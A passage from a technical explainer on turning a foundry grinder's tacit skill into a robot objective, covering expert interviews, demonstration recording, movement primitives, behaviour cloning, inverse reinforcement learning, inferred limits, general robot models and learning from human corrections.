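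Two hours per incident is a lot to ask of a production grinder, and the method takes practice. Militello led the development of a shorter set of techniques for people who have not studied psychology. In the first, which takes at most 20 minutes, the expert divides the job into three to six steps and says which need difficult thinking. In the second, the expert gives short examples of particular kinds of expertise, such as spotting something abnormal or working around faulty equipment. In the third, the expert works through a made-up problem, and the interviewer asks about each decision. For this last technique, a foundry could give every grinder the same awkward casting and compare what they noticed.

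Militello tested the techniques with 23 psychology graduate students. After a six-hour workshop, the students interviewed firefighters or naval electronic warfare technicians, and experts then rated the material they had collected. She reports that it was relevant, accurate and mostly about thinking, as intended. An engineer could therefore probably learn the techniques in a day or two. It is less certain that they would work as well for grinding, which depends more on manual skill.

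*Application of ethnography and cognitive task analysis to elicit expert knowledge* (Tan, Seva and Helander, 2007) reports an encouraging trial on cosmetic car repair, in which the researchers took hands-on training and interviewed an expert. The interviews brought out cues and judgements that the training had not conveyed. The researchers also ran into language barriers and had trouble explaining abstract ideas such as cognition, which is a good reason to ask a grinder about belts and edges rather than about her "decision process".

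### How much experts leave out

The best figures on what experts omit come from surgery. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They also interviewed three more surgeons, drew up a reference list of 46 steps, and counted how many the teachers had left out.

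| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average share omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 73% |

Even when the teachers mentioned an action, they often didn't explain it. They described how to do it for only 13% of the action steps.

The same three experts then took part in cognitive task analysis interviews. When simply asked to describe the operation, they covered 44% of the steps on average, or about 20 of the 46. Prompting raised this to 66%, or about 31. That is a large gain for the effort an interview takes, but the experts still left out a third of the steps.

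The figures are rough because the sample is only three people and the 73% is based on only five decision steps. The true number of omissions could be higher, since the reference list also came from interviews and would not include a step that every surgeon forgot. On the other hand, some "omissions" may be steps that a particular surgeon does differently or considers unnecessary.

How well these findings apply to a factory depends on the kind of step. The surgeons left things out because practice had made them automatic, and a grinder with twenty years of experience has had at least as much time to stop noticing what she does. But an engineer at the foundry can watch her grind hundreds of fittings and identify many of the omitted actions without asking. Watching reveals much less about decisions, since someone who considers changing the belt and keeps it looks the same as someone who never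 thought about it. Omissions are also hard to count in a continuous step such as blending an edge. The percentages therefore can't predict how much a grinder will leave out, but they are good evidence that one unprompted explanation from one expert is a poor basis for a robot's objective. Interviewing several grinders helps, unless they all leave out the same things.

### What inspectors could put into words

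The inspection study by Johnson and colleagues, also at Cranfield, tried to measure how much of a factory job is tacit. The researchers spent twelve days at two British aerospace sites. They watched and questioned 12 inspectors at a site that made new components, and nine at a site that overhauled used ones. They then broke the work into steps and coded each by the kind of thinking behind it, using a scheme from the engineer Jens Rasmussen:

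- Skill: the worker recognises the situation and responds automatically.
- Rule: she consciously applies a rule she has learned.
- Knowledge: she reasons her way through something unfamiliar.

Johnson and colleagues treated skill as the tacit part of inspectors' knowledge. Skill made up 15% of all codes at the first site and 18% at the second. For the steps where inspectors searched for defects, it made up 30% of the codes at the first site and 50% at the second. The 50% figure applies only to those steps at that site, though Cabour and colleagues later cited the study as showing that up to 50% of the knowledge inspectors use is tacit.

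The other 80-odd per cent is not necessarily ready for a machine. The totals are small (41 codes at one site and 89 at the other, with some steps given two). More importantly, Johnson and colleagues point out that they were coding visible behaviour and what inspectors said about it, and that people find procedures easier to put into words than tacit skill. The method therefore finds most of what inspectors can talk about but may miss skills they can't describe.

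It is also hard to tell from the coding whether anyone had written the knowledge down. Inspectors at both sites first checked the places where they had previously found defects bad enough to scrap a part. They could explain this well enough, but the sites' work standards did not appear to list those places, which makes this relational knowledge in Collins's terms.

At the overhaul site, inspectors cleaned the dirty parts by hand before formally inspecting them, and they felt and looked for damage as they cleaned. A plant that bought a washing machine to save their time would also remove an undocumented inspection. The foundry should look for other tasks that double as inspections. If its grinder feels the edge of each fitting as she turns it over for the next pass, using a robot gripper to turn the fitting will unintentionally eliminate that check.

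Both Cranfield teams took their analysis back to experts. At the aerospace sites, the inspectors reviewed it during the last visits and could correct errors and omissions. In the welding study, one of the two welders checked it, followed by an expert who had not taken part. The outside check is worth the extra effort because an expert reading her own account may fill gaps from memory without noticing them. Johnson and colleagues concede that the whole process is too long and laborious for routine industrial use. The foundry might reserve it for the few steps where a mistake ruins the part.

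### When the stated reason is wrong

A more serious objection to interviews is that experts make up reasons. A person who acts automatically may not know what prompted the action and, when asked why, may sincerely offer a plausible but wrong theory. One craftsman in the Sheffield research had a theory about his technique that his practice contradicted, and he reconsidered it only when he saw himself on video. A robot programmed with his theory would have done something he did not do.

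The usual evidence that these interviews are reliable doesn't answer the objection. Militello cites a study in which people gave the same account of an incident three and five months later. This shows that their memories were stable, but people can repeat an invented reason consistently too. She also cites a study in which nurses who had not been interviewed judged the findings accurate. This is stronger evidence, though nurses with the same training may share the same mistaken theory.

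Asking experts for their reasons during the work gives them less time to form a theory about what they did. In one of Cabour and colleagues' logs, an inspector stops at 7:16 and touches a spot on the part. At 7:18 he remarks that it feels sharp around the edge and is probably a nick, and at 7:19 he takes a magnifying glass and finds raised metal. He gives his reason within minutes of the action, and it fits what he was seen to do with his hands. Walker suggests building such questions into the machine. Whenever an operator selects a tool or a speed, the system would log the choice and ask for the reason before allowing the next step. The question would come at the right moment, but an operator in a hurry may well give whatever answer gets the machine moving.

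Experts' stated reasons for their actions can also be compared with measurements. Lenat, Cheminat and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Welding Robotization via Operator Skill Identification, Modeling, and Human-Machine Collaboration*, plan to record welders' movements and the sound and temperature of the weld, then show the welders video of their work and ask why they moved as they did. So far they have published the plan and some sensor trials, so it is too early to say how often the reasons and the recordings agree.

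The most convincing way to check an expert's stated reason is to test it as a prediction. Cabour and colleagues had two experienced inspectors map every defect on five engine parts and record its dimensions and the correct verdict. Other inspectors then examined the same parts while thinking aloud, so the researchers could compare what they said with these answers. The researchers also withheld some information to see how the inspectors coped without it.

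The foundry can do the same with the edge (again, the numbers are illustrative). The grinder says she eases off when the belt's pitch rises. The engineer turns this into a rule that she eases off when the pitch rises by 3%, and checks it against recordings of her next 40 fittings. The rule predicts the moment correctly on 34. But the drag lessens as the pitch rises, so a rule based on drag might do equally well. To test whether she needs the pitch, she puts on ear defenders that block the sound of the belt and grinds a few scrap fittings. If she eases off in the same place as before, she does not need the pitch, even if she believes she does.

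A grinder's mistaken account of their own thinking may not matter much for the robot, because a rule based on it could still produce good fittings. But the rule could fail when conditions change. Pitch and drag change together on the usual belt, but they may not on a new type, and a robot following the wrong one would then press too hard. A stated reason is therefore worth testing wherever two cues normally occur together and a mistake would be expensive.

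### From cues to measurable features

The engineers who build a robot need fieldwork results in a form they can use. Cabour and colleagues asked automation engineers what they wanted from the fieldwork, and the engineers asked for decision rules, especially where the manual gave no criteria. One said, "If we have this information, we'll code it."

Nicks and dents can look alike, so the inspectors told them apart by running a stylus over the mark to feel for raised metal, which usually surrounds a nick but not a dent. The permitted depth differs by type of damage, so whether a mark of a given size can be repaired may depend on whether it is a nick or a dent. Once the engineers knew that the inspectors were checking for raised metal, they could look for it in a three-dimensional scan.

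Connected Everything (2018), a British research network, separates "hard" knowledge that a computer can already record, such as tool paths and speeds, from "soft" knowledge, such as which polishing pad to choose, what to do about a defect and when the surface is good enough to stop. Walker recommends logging as much as possible automatically and reserving interviews for the reasons, the tricks of the trade and the ways of recovering from errors.

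Sensors have to be tested on the shop floor to find out whether they can record a given cue. In the trials by Lenat and colleagues, light from the welding arc made a marker-tracking camera lose sight of a marker on the welder's arm for about five seconds and badly distorted a depth camera's image. A gaze tracker was no use behind the welding hood. The arc did not affect motion sensors worn on the body. Grinding has no arc, but it produces sparks, dust and vibration, so the foundry should expect some sensors to work poorly there too.

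The table below shows what the interviews and observation might yield for the fitting. All entries are illustrative. "No sensor" means that nothing in this foundry's grinding cell records the cue, although a suitable instrument may exist elsewhere. The engineer should keep those rows and assign each to a named person. The limits come either from what the grinder said or from measurements of her work. They are only candidates, and the engineer still has to test them against recorded demonstrations before combining them into a written objective.

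| Cue the grinder uses | Measurable feature | Candidate limit or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Belt's pitch drops when she presses too hard | Main frequency picked up by a microphone | Reduce force if it falls 5% below its unloaded value |
| Drag of the casting against her hands | Contact force at the robot's wrist | Never above 40 newtons |
| Thin edge coming up | Distance to the edge, from a scan of the casting | Drop from 20 to 8 newtons in the last 5 mm |
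| Metal starts to change colour | Surface temperature from an infrared camera | Lift off at 180 °C |
| Heat without progress | Temperature rise per tenth of a millimetre removed | Stop and ask for a belt change if it doubles |
| Burnt smell of a glazed belt | No sensor | Operator checks the belt every 20 fittings |
| Roughness or a burr under her thumb as she turns the part | No sensor | Operator feels the edge of each finished part |
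| Surface looks even under the lamp | No sensor (the roughness gauge covers only one spot) | Inspector compares the part with a boundary sample |

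## Learning from recorded demonstrations

The interviews gave the engineer candidate rules, such as reducing the force from 20 newtons to 8 in the last 5 mm before a thin edge. The engineer can use recordings of the grinder at work to test those rules and to get numbers the grinder can't give. The engineer first has to choose how to record her, because every method changes the work a little, and the force she applies is the easiest thing to measure incorrectly.

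### Ways to record

The engineer can record the grinder's demonstration by putting sensors on the tool or part she holds, having her guide the robot arm by hand or steer it remotely (teleoperation), or filming her.

| Method | What it captures well | What it distorts | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors on a hand tool, or on a handle that holds the part | The expert's own motion at close to her normal pace | Extra weight and an unfamiliar grip | Direct reading, after correction for weight |
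| Guiding the robot arm | Motions the robot can physically repeat | The arm's weight and friction slow her hand | Direct reading, if she pushes on the arm and not on the tool |
| Teleoperation | The robot's sensor readings alongside the commands it received | She loses the feel of the part unless the controls push back | True contact force, but she may have judged it by eye |
| Video | The order of steps, and how she holds and turns the part | Hands and sparks hide the point of contact | None |

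A force sensor measures every force acting on it, including the weight of the part. If the grinder holds a half-kilogram casting on a sensor-equipped handle, the casting's weight can add about 5 newtons to the reading, and tilting the casting shifts that force between the sensor's axes. The engineer therefore also has to record the tilt and subtract the weight.

If the grinder at the foundry guides an arm by pushing on the tool itself, a sensor mounted behind the tool reads her push and the workpiece's resistance together. Ke, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Grinding Skills Learning Based on Geodesic Length Dynamic Motion Primitives*, avoided this by fixing the handle to the end of the arm and putting the sensor between the arm and the grinding tool. But their operator, who had practised the motion 200 times, demonstrated how to grind an edge with the tool switched off. The tool removed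 no metal and hardly vibrated, so the log contains the force the operator expected to need and no reactions to the cut. If the grinder demonstrated this way, she would lose the belt's pitch and drag, the cues she says she works by.

Guiding can also exclude good teachers. Two professional welders, for example, could not adapt to Erden and Billard's robot. Teleoperation suits jobs that a person can do by sight, such as moving aluminium plates into a box. The best starting point for the fitting is a sensor-equipped handle, with a microphone to record the sound of the belt and a camera to show which step each part of the data belongs to.

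### Recording two polishers

Kalt, Monfared and Jackson (2016), in *Towards an Automated Polishing System*, built a handle that held a small steel part on a force and torque sensor. The handle also carried a motion sensor and reflective markers that two cameras tracked. In a laboratory, two highly skilled polishers used it to take off a thick layer, remove grinding marks and repair defects that the researchers had made at known places. They said they could work with it comfortably after some trial runs.

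The experts pressed the part against the abrasive in one place, slid it along in straight lines, or followed its curve while turning it to keep the surface square to the belt. To remove more or less metal, they kept the force steady and changed their speed. Kalt's doctoral thesis, *Development of an Integrated Robotic Polishing System* (2016), puts the average force at 10 newtons and gives one pass every five seconds as an example of the pace.

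The foundry shouldn't copy the 10-newton average, because it applies only to those parts and abrasives. An average also doesn't show peaks in force. A polisher who presses with 5 newtons for four-fifths of the time and 30 newtons for the rest would average 10 newtons too, but the 30 could ruin a thin edge.

The steady force in Kalt and colleagues' study seems to conflict with Sanchez-Salas and colleagues' finding that two of three operators pressed harder as the wheel wore down. Both findings can be right, because Kalt and colleagues did not study abrasive wear. They also left out sound, because hearing protection makes it an unreliable cue, and did not try to reproduce the feel of vibration, although they accept that polishers use both.

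Kalt then built a trial robotic system based on these findings. In laboratory tests with expert operators, it polished parts with various profiles without being given their geometry in advance. That is useful to a subcontractor whose customers won't release design files, but the tests do not establish how many parts would pass inspection in production.

### Recording the result as well as the motion

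Ng and colleagues combined the recordings from their belt grinder with laser scans of the workpiece before and after grinding. They fed the force, path and feed rate (how fast the tool moves along the surface) into a mathematical model that predicts how much metal comes off at each point. They then calibrated the model against the amount the operator had removed.

As an illustration, suppose a very simple model of this type gives the depth removed as k × F / v, where F is the force, v is the feed rate and k depends on the belt and the metal. The grinder presses with 10 newtons at 20 mm per second, and the scans show that 0.10 mm was removed, so k is 0.2. If the next casting needs 0.15 mm removed and the robot also presses with 10 newtons, it should move at 0.2 × 10 / 0.15, or about 13 mm per second, a speed the grinder never demonstrated.

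A plant can avoid many expensive trials on test pieces because the operator's ordinary work supplies the data. *Programming a Robot for Conformance Grinding of Complex Shapes* (Ng, Chan and colleagues, 2017) presents the method as a way to reduce the effort of automating manual finishing.

The removal model describes how a belt removes metal at a given force and speed, so the 2014 paper overstates its scope in calling the operator's skill "encapsulated" in it. The grinder's judgement lies in where she removed metal and how much, which the difference between the two scans records for one casting. To predict what she would do with the next casting, the engineer has to relate the metal she removed to features of the starting shape, such as the height of the seam.

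### Replaying an adapted motion

The simplest use of a recording is to play it back, as General Electric's machines did in the 1940s, but that works only if every part has the same shape and sits in the same place. A dynamic movement primitive is a set of equations that makes a recorded motion adjustable. For one coordinate y of the tool's position, the standard version is:

τż = α(β(g − y) − z) + f(x)

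τẏ = z

τẋ = −αₓx

A dot means rate of change, g is the goal, z is the velocity multiplied by τ, and τ sets the motion's duration. The term with α and β acts like a damped spring that pulls the tool towards the goal. *Adaptive Tuning of Robotic Polishing Skills based on Force Feedback Model* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) sets β to α/4, which makes the spring settle without overshooting. The phase x shrinks from 1 towards 0 during the motion, at a rate set by αₓ. The forcing term f(x) adds a push that gives the motion the shape the expert demonstrated.

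The engineer uses the equations as follows:

1. Record the position over time and calculate the velocity and acceleration.
2. Work out what push the spring would have needed at each moment to follow the recording: f = τż − α(β(g − y) − z).
3. Store that push as a weighted sum of overlapping bell-shaped curves spread along x, multiplied by x so that it fades out at the end.
4. For a new part, change the start, the goal or the duration, and let the equations generate the motion.

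The tool still reaches the new goal because only the spring acts on it by the end. But in the standard version the phase advances with time, so if a rough patch slows the tool, the force scheduled for the next stretch arrives too early. Ke and colleagues tie the phase to how far the tool has travelled and turned, so that position, angle and force stay synchronised at any speed. Their largest error in reproducing the tool's angle was 61% below that of one earlier method and 32% below that of another. In a very small test, they also ground one aluminium part with the new method and one with an earlier method. At ten measured points, the new method gave an edge closer to the intended 45 degrees, with less variation.

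In a second experiment, closer to craft work, the researchers covered a curved surface with putty and then with black paint, about 2 mm thick on one half and 1 mm on the other. A craftsman guided the robot roughly over the area, and the robot generated its own finer passes. It removed almost all the paint and left the putty intact, pressing harder where the paint was thick. But the method stores force by position on the surface, so if the next part had its thick paint on the other side, the robot would still press hardest where the first part's paint had been thick. Ke and colleagues intend to add visual feedback on the result.

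In a separate check, the generated paths stayed within 3 mm and 8 degrees of paths calculated from a design model. That may be good enough for stripping paint, but on the fitting, a 3 mm error would cover most of the 5 mm in which the grinder eases off.

Adapting the motion to a new part can also defeat the grinder's purpose. Suppose the grinder demonstrates on a face 100 mm long and eases off over the last 5 mm, where the metal is thin. The thin part is 5 mm wide on every face, but the recording doesn't include that fact. A primitive that stores force by the fraction of the path completed will ease off over the last 5% of any face. On a 50 mm face, that is only the last 2.5 mm, so the robot will press with full force on the other 2.5 mm of thin metal.

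Another problem is that a workpiece rarely sits exactly where it did during the recording. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues recorded polishing motions under different contact conditions and trained a neural network to convert an error in contact force into a change in the motion. Their network's training error was 84% lower than an existing network's on one dataset and 79% lower on another. Training error measures how closely the network reproduced the recorded adjustments, so it is only an indirect measure of how well the metal was polished. The robot also needs a target force, which this method takes from the original demonstration.

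### Copying actions

Behaviour cloning trains a policy, π, to choose actions from sensor readings instead of storing a path. The engineer divides the recordings into moments and pairs what the robot's sensors would have read at each moment, s, with what the expert did, a. Training then adjusts π so that its output is close to the expert's action, often by minimising the sum of (π(s) − a)² over all the pairs. If distance to the edge is one of the inputs, and the recordings show 20 newtons at 30 mm from the edge and 8 newtons at 4 mm, the policy can learn to link force to distance. That would solve the problem of the 50 mm face.

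The main weakness of cloning is that small mistakes can build up. The grinder's recordings contain only the situations that her own good work produces. If the robot drifts slightly off her path, it reaches a position for which it has no examples, acts less accurately there, and drifts further. Suppose it makes ten decisions a second for three minutes, for a total of T = 1,800, and each decision has a probability ε of 1 in 100,000 of being a slip from which it can't recover. Fewer than one run in fifty goes wrong, but every decision after a slip is bad, so the average number of bad decisions per run is about εT²/2, or 16. If the robot could recover at once, the average would be εT, or 0.018. Doubling the length of the job quadruples the average without recovery but only doubles it with recovery.

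A cloned policy can also rely on the wrong input. Force changes slowly, so the best single predictor of the grinder's force is usually her force a tenth of a second earlier. A policy that receives this earlier force as an input can match the recordings very well by repeating it, and then fail to ease off at the edge. If the recordings mix two grinders' styles, minimising the squared error pushes the policy towards their average. Some newer methods avoid this by learning the whole spread of likely actions and choosing one. Engineers deal with drift by recording extra demonstrations that start from bad positions, or by having a person take over when the robot goes off course.

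### Inferring the cost function

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the recordings as evidence of what the expert was trying to achieve. The maximum-entropy version applies the choice model introduced earlier to whole ways of doing the job. If ζ is one way of grinding the fitting and Φ(ζ) lists its feature totals, then:

P(ζ) = exp(−w·Φ(ζ)) / Σ exp(−w·Φ(ζ′))

The sum runs over every way, ζ′, that the expert could have done the task. There is no separate β because the weights w absorb it, so larger weights mean more consistent choices. The name comes from the fact that, of all the probability distributions that give the same average features as the demonstrations, this one requires the fewest other assumptions.

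Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that there are three ways to grind the fitting and that the engineer has 20 recordings.

| Way of grinding | Minutes | Edge loss (tenths of a mm) | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Careful | 3 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Slow | 6 | 0.1 | 4 |

The grinder averaged 3.4 minutes and 0.72 tenths of a millimetre of edge loss. The engineer starts with both weights at zero, so the three ways are equally likely and the predicted averages are 3.67 minutes and 0.87 tenths. Both are too high, so the algorithm raises both weights a little, which penalises time and edge loss more heavily, and predicts again. It continues until the predicted averages match the grinder's, at weights of about 0.51 per minute and 1.07 per tenth of a millimetre. According to these weights, the grinder will work about 2.1 minutes longer to save a tenth of a millimetre at the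 edge, a figure she probably could not have given in an interview.

The result depends on including the slow pass. Without it, the recordings show only that she chose the careful pass over the quick one by three to one. Many pairs of weights predict that, including 0 and 0.73, and 2 and 2.07. Under the first pair she would spend any amount of time to protect the edge, while under the second she would spend about one minute per tenth of a millimetre. Recording more of the same two passes would not show which pair is right. Larian and colleagues' proof implies that the engineer needs castings that force her to make a different trade-off.

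A real job can be done in far more than three ways, so the algorithm has to estimate the sum in the formula by simulating many of them. Simulating a grinding pass requires predicting how much metal it removes, which a calibrated model like the one from Ng and colleagues could do. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore takes more work than cloning, but it is worthwhile when belts, parts or robots will change, because the robot can use the same cost function to plan a new motion.

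### Tolerance or tiredness

Differences between recordings can be informative. If the grinder's tilt varies widely on the thick faces but hardly at all near the edge, the tilt probably matters more near the edge. The maximum-entropy formula can be used to convert this variation into a weight. Suppose the penalty for tilting the part away from the ideal angle is w × (error in degrees)². Under the formula, her angles then follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, where w = 1/(2σ²). If σ is 8 degrees on the thick faces and 2 degrees near the edge, the weights are 0.0078 and 0.125, so the penalty for the same error is 16 times as large near the edge.

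This reasoning assumes that her movements vary only where the variation does no harm, but they may also vary because she is tired. Suppose the engineer records 40 fittings over a shift. On the thick faces, her force ranges between 16 and 24 newtons with no trend, and the scans show that every face came out within tolerance. That variation looks harmless, so the objective should leave the robot free to use any force in that range. Near the edge, her tilt varies by 1 degree over the first ten fittings and 4 degrees over the last ten, and the edge loss grows with it. An algorithm that pooled all 40 recordings would treat the tilt as nearly irrelevant, and the resulting objective would allow the larger variation from the end of her shift.

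The engineer can spot fatigue by plotting each recorded quantity against the time of day and the result on the part. A worn belt can produce a similar trend, so the engineer should also test the effects of a new belt and a rest separately. If the expert's force rises as the belt ages and the parts stay good, she is compensating for wear, and the robot needs to learn that relationship instead of a wider range of permitted forces.

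Low variation in demonstrations can also mislead a learning algorithm. Kalt and colleagues suggest that their polishers held the force constant because force is easy for a hand to feel and control. An algorithm would treat the narrow spread in force as a strict requirement, although the researchers say that changing either force or speed can change how much metal comes off. They do recommend that a robot vary its speed, but their reason is that a machine can control speed more accurately than force.

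### What recordings leave out

Recordings do not show why an expert did something. At thin edges, the polishers in Kalt and colleagues' study switched from following the curve to moving the part in straight lines. The researchers attributed this to the limits of human dexterity, since following a curve on a thin edge takes extremely accurate control. They expected that a robot with good enough sensing could cover the whole surface in one routine, slowing down for the thin parts. A robot that copied the switch to straight lines might therefore be compensating for a human limitation it does not have.

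An expert also avoids problems, so her recordings contain few of them. If a grinder never lets the metal get hotter than 150 °C, her recordings don't show what happens at 200 °C. They also don't show how to free a casting jammed against the belt guard if she never jams one, though a robot with a slightly crooked grip may soon need to do so. She may also set a cracked casting aside before anyone switches on the sensors, in which case a robot trained on the recordings may learn to put every casting on the belt.

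The foundry can fill some of these gaps by keeping the sensors running while she sorts the castings, and by asking her to rescue scrap parts that someone else has started badly. It shouldn't ask her to demonstrate dangerous limits. The engineer can look for those by running the robot on scrap, behind its guards and with nobody nearby.

### Inferring hard limits

An action the expert never takes can also be evidence about her objectives, if it would have been to her advantage. Suppose that pressing with 50 newtons would finish the fitting in one minute and take only 0.05 mm off the edge. With the original weights of 0.5 per minute and 1 per tenth of a millimetre, its cost is 1, compared with 3 for the quick pass, 2 for the careful one and 3.1 for the slow one. Under the choice model, she should press hard 62% of the time. The chance that she would avoid it in all of five independent recordings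 is below 1%, so if she does, the cost function is probably missing something.

Algorithms that infer limits work on this principle. They search for ways of working that the cost function favours but the expert never uses, and test the effect of forbidding them. Forbidding the hard press removes its term from the sum in the formula, which makes each action she took more probable. The algorithm keeps a limit if it raises the probability of the recordings enough.

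Many different limits can rule out the same action. If pressing with 50 newtons also heats the metal to 220 °C and makes the casting vibrate, a limit on force, temperature, vibration or any combination of them would explain her behaviour equally well. The value of a force limit is also uncertain. If she never went above 28 newtons in the recordings and the list contains nothing between 28 and 50, every force limit in that range fits equally well, including the 40 newtons in the foundry's draft. If the list does contain attractive options in between, the best-fitting limit is the tightest one, 28 newtons, because it rules out the most things she didn't do. But 28 newtons may only be the hardest she happened to press that week. A high penalty instead of a hard limit could also explain her behaviour.

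The choice affects safety because, when conditions change, a robot can stay within one possible limit while exceeding another. On a worn belt, the metal may reach 220 °C at only 25 newtons, and a robot with only a force limit will burn it. The foundry could start by enforcing all the plausible limits at their tightest values, and relax each one only after the grinder has explained it or a trial on scrap has shown it to be unnecessary. This makes the robot slow and quick to call for help at first, but limits that are too loose can damage parts or injure someone.

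### General robot models in factories

The methods described so far train a robot for one job. Several companies now train general models on demonstrations of many jobs, then adapt them to a particular one. A vision-language-action model uses camera images and an instruction in words to produce the robot's movements. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest model of this kind on 10 November 2026, calling it the company's most capable so far.

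Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, using Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robot. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the robot took loose metal brackets, sorted them and placed them in designated containers with a 96% success rate. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while another model tracked the workflow. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) adds that the brackets had to match the order of the cars on the line, and that the company did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line.

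If the 96% applies to single brackets, a set of ten would be entirely right only about 66% of the time (0.96^10). If it applies to complete sets, the result is much stronger. Either way, it measures whether the right part reached the right place, which a camera can check and a person can judge without twenty years of experience.

The trial also shows how quickly engineers can now adapt such a model. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 智东西, quotes Apptronik's chief executive as saying that performance rose markedly after a few weeks of further training and fell only slightly on the real line. The developers combined real demonstrations with thousands of simulated exercises that another Google model generated from images of actual scenes. Grinding may benefit less, because a belt that wears and metal that heats up are harder to simulate than a bracket in a bin.

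Laboratory results vary widely by task. The table adds some success rates for the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, from humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Each rate applies only to the named task.

| Task | Model | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 100% (earlier model 5%) | 智东西 |
| Closing a toolbox lid | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% (earlier model 0%) | 智东西 |
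| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% (earlier model 0%) | 智东西 |
| Folding trousers | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 40% (earlier model 0%) | 智东西 |
| Precise insertion, two-finger gripper | Gemini Robotics 2 | 89.6% | humanoid.guide |
| Unscrewing a light bulb, five-finger hand | Gemini Robotics 2 | 92% | humanoid.guide |
| Screwing in a light bulb, five-finger hand | Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% | humanoid.guide |

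The improvement from one model to the next is large, and some of these tasks involve continuous contact. None of the tasks has a requirement like the fitting's, where the robot can complete every movement and still leave the edge 0.2 mm too thin. The difference between screwing a bulb in and taking it out may come from having to line up the thread, which people do largely by feel.

Google DeepMind also relied on more than demonstrations for safety. Its new model adjusts its movements during a task to avoid physical hazards, and 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people.

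The foundry could reasonably try a general model on loading castings and sorting finished fittings, and keep force-controlled grinding as a separate skill with its own recordings.

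## Learning from the expert's corrections

A robot trained on the grinder's recordings will still get some castings wrong, and she'll often see or hear the problem before the engineer does. Her corrections cover situations the recordings lack, and they take less effort than a full demonstration because she acts only when something is wrong. But a correction shows what she changed and not why, so a robot can easily learn the wrong lesson from it.

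### Ways to correct a robot

The grinder can push the arm, adjust one variable during a run, take over control, or mark a finished part for rework. Which of these is practical depends on the fault and on how close her hands would come to the belt.

| Correction | Practical when | Near a running belt |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the arm | The path or tilt is wrong and the robot moves slowly | Unsafe, so stop the belt or practise well away from it |
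| Adjusting one variable, such as force, with a knob | The path is right but the pressure or speed is wrong | Suitable from outside the robot's reach, if she can still see and hear the work |
| Taking over with a joystick | The robot is stuck, or one knob can't fix the problem | Suitable from outside its reach, with the hard limits still active |
| Marking a finished part | The fault shows only on inspection and more grinding would cure it | Safe, because she does it away from the belt |

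Marking a part is the easiest kind of correction to arrange. The mark shows where the result fell short, and the engineer can look up the force and speed the robot used there. But the mark comes too late to save an edge that is already too thin.

Pushing the arm can still help if the person makes the correction after the run. In *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa et al., 2023), people guided the arm through a complete corrected motion after each run. The method learns path and speed separately, so a person can show the right path first and the right speed later. A foundry could do this with the belt off, although the grinder would then lose the belt's pitch and drag as cues.

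A robot that people push also has to yield at a suitable rate. Van der Spaa (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences for Physical Human-Robot Cooperation*, describes a controller that gradually slackens the arm while a person pushes against it and stiffens it again once they stop. The people who tried it differed on how fast the robot should yield. A slack arm would be dangerous while holding a casting against a moving belt, which is another reason to push the arm only when the belt is off.

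### From a push to new weights

Robots that people can push usually behave like a spring. They yield, then return to the planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as evidence that the objective is wrong. Their robot works as follows:

1. It plans the motion that its current weights rate best.
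2. When someone pushes, it bends the planned motion smoothly in the direction of the push, as an estimate of what the person wants.
3. It adds up the features of the planned and the corrected motion.
4. It changes the weights, plans again and carries on with the job.

In terms of cost, the change in step 4 is:

new weights = old weights − α(features of corrected motion − features of planned motion)

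The learning rate, α, sets how far one correction moves the weights. The original rule has a plus sign because it uses a reward. Bajcsy and colleagues derive the rule from the choice model, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values.

Suppose the grinder corrects a pass so that the robot presses more lightly and takes longer. The engineer has normalised the features (put them on comparable scales), and α is 0.05. The numbers are illustrative.

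| Feature | Planned | Corrected | Change | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 12 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.9 |
| Force | 30 | 22 | −8 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9 |

The weight on force rises because she reduced the force, and the weight on time falls because she accepted a longer pass. With the new weights, the planned pass scores 36 and the corrected one 30.6, where lower is better, so the robot will favour gentler passes.

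The old weights already gave the corrected pass a lower cost, 23 against 25. The robot's planner should have found a pass like it but did not, perhaps because it searched only close to a stored motion. The rule changes the weights anyway. An engineer should compare the two costs under the old weights before accepting an update, because fixing a planning fault requires a better planner. Preventing weights from falling below zero is also sensible. Ten corrections like this one would bring the weight on time to zero, and an eleventh would reward the robot for being slow.

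Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and a robot arm that carried a cup. The arm started each of three tasks with a wrong objective: it tilted the cup, lifted it too high or carried it over a laptop. The learning robot needed less force and time from the participants than a spring-like robot that learned nothing, and it came closer to the right motion. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot. They did not find it more predictable, and one remarked that a hard enough push seemed to make it "fall into another mode".

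The researchers had chosen the right motion and shown it to the participants, and the robot already had the features it needed. The experiment therefore shows that people can convey a known aim by pushing the robot. A grinder who corrects a robot has to convey an aim that nobody has written down, and that aim may involve a feature nobody has thought of.

### Side effects and missing features

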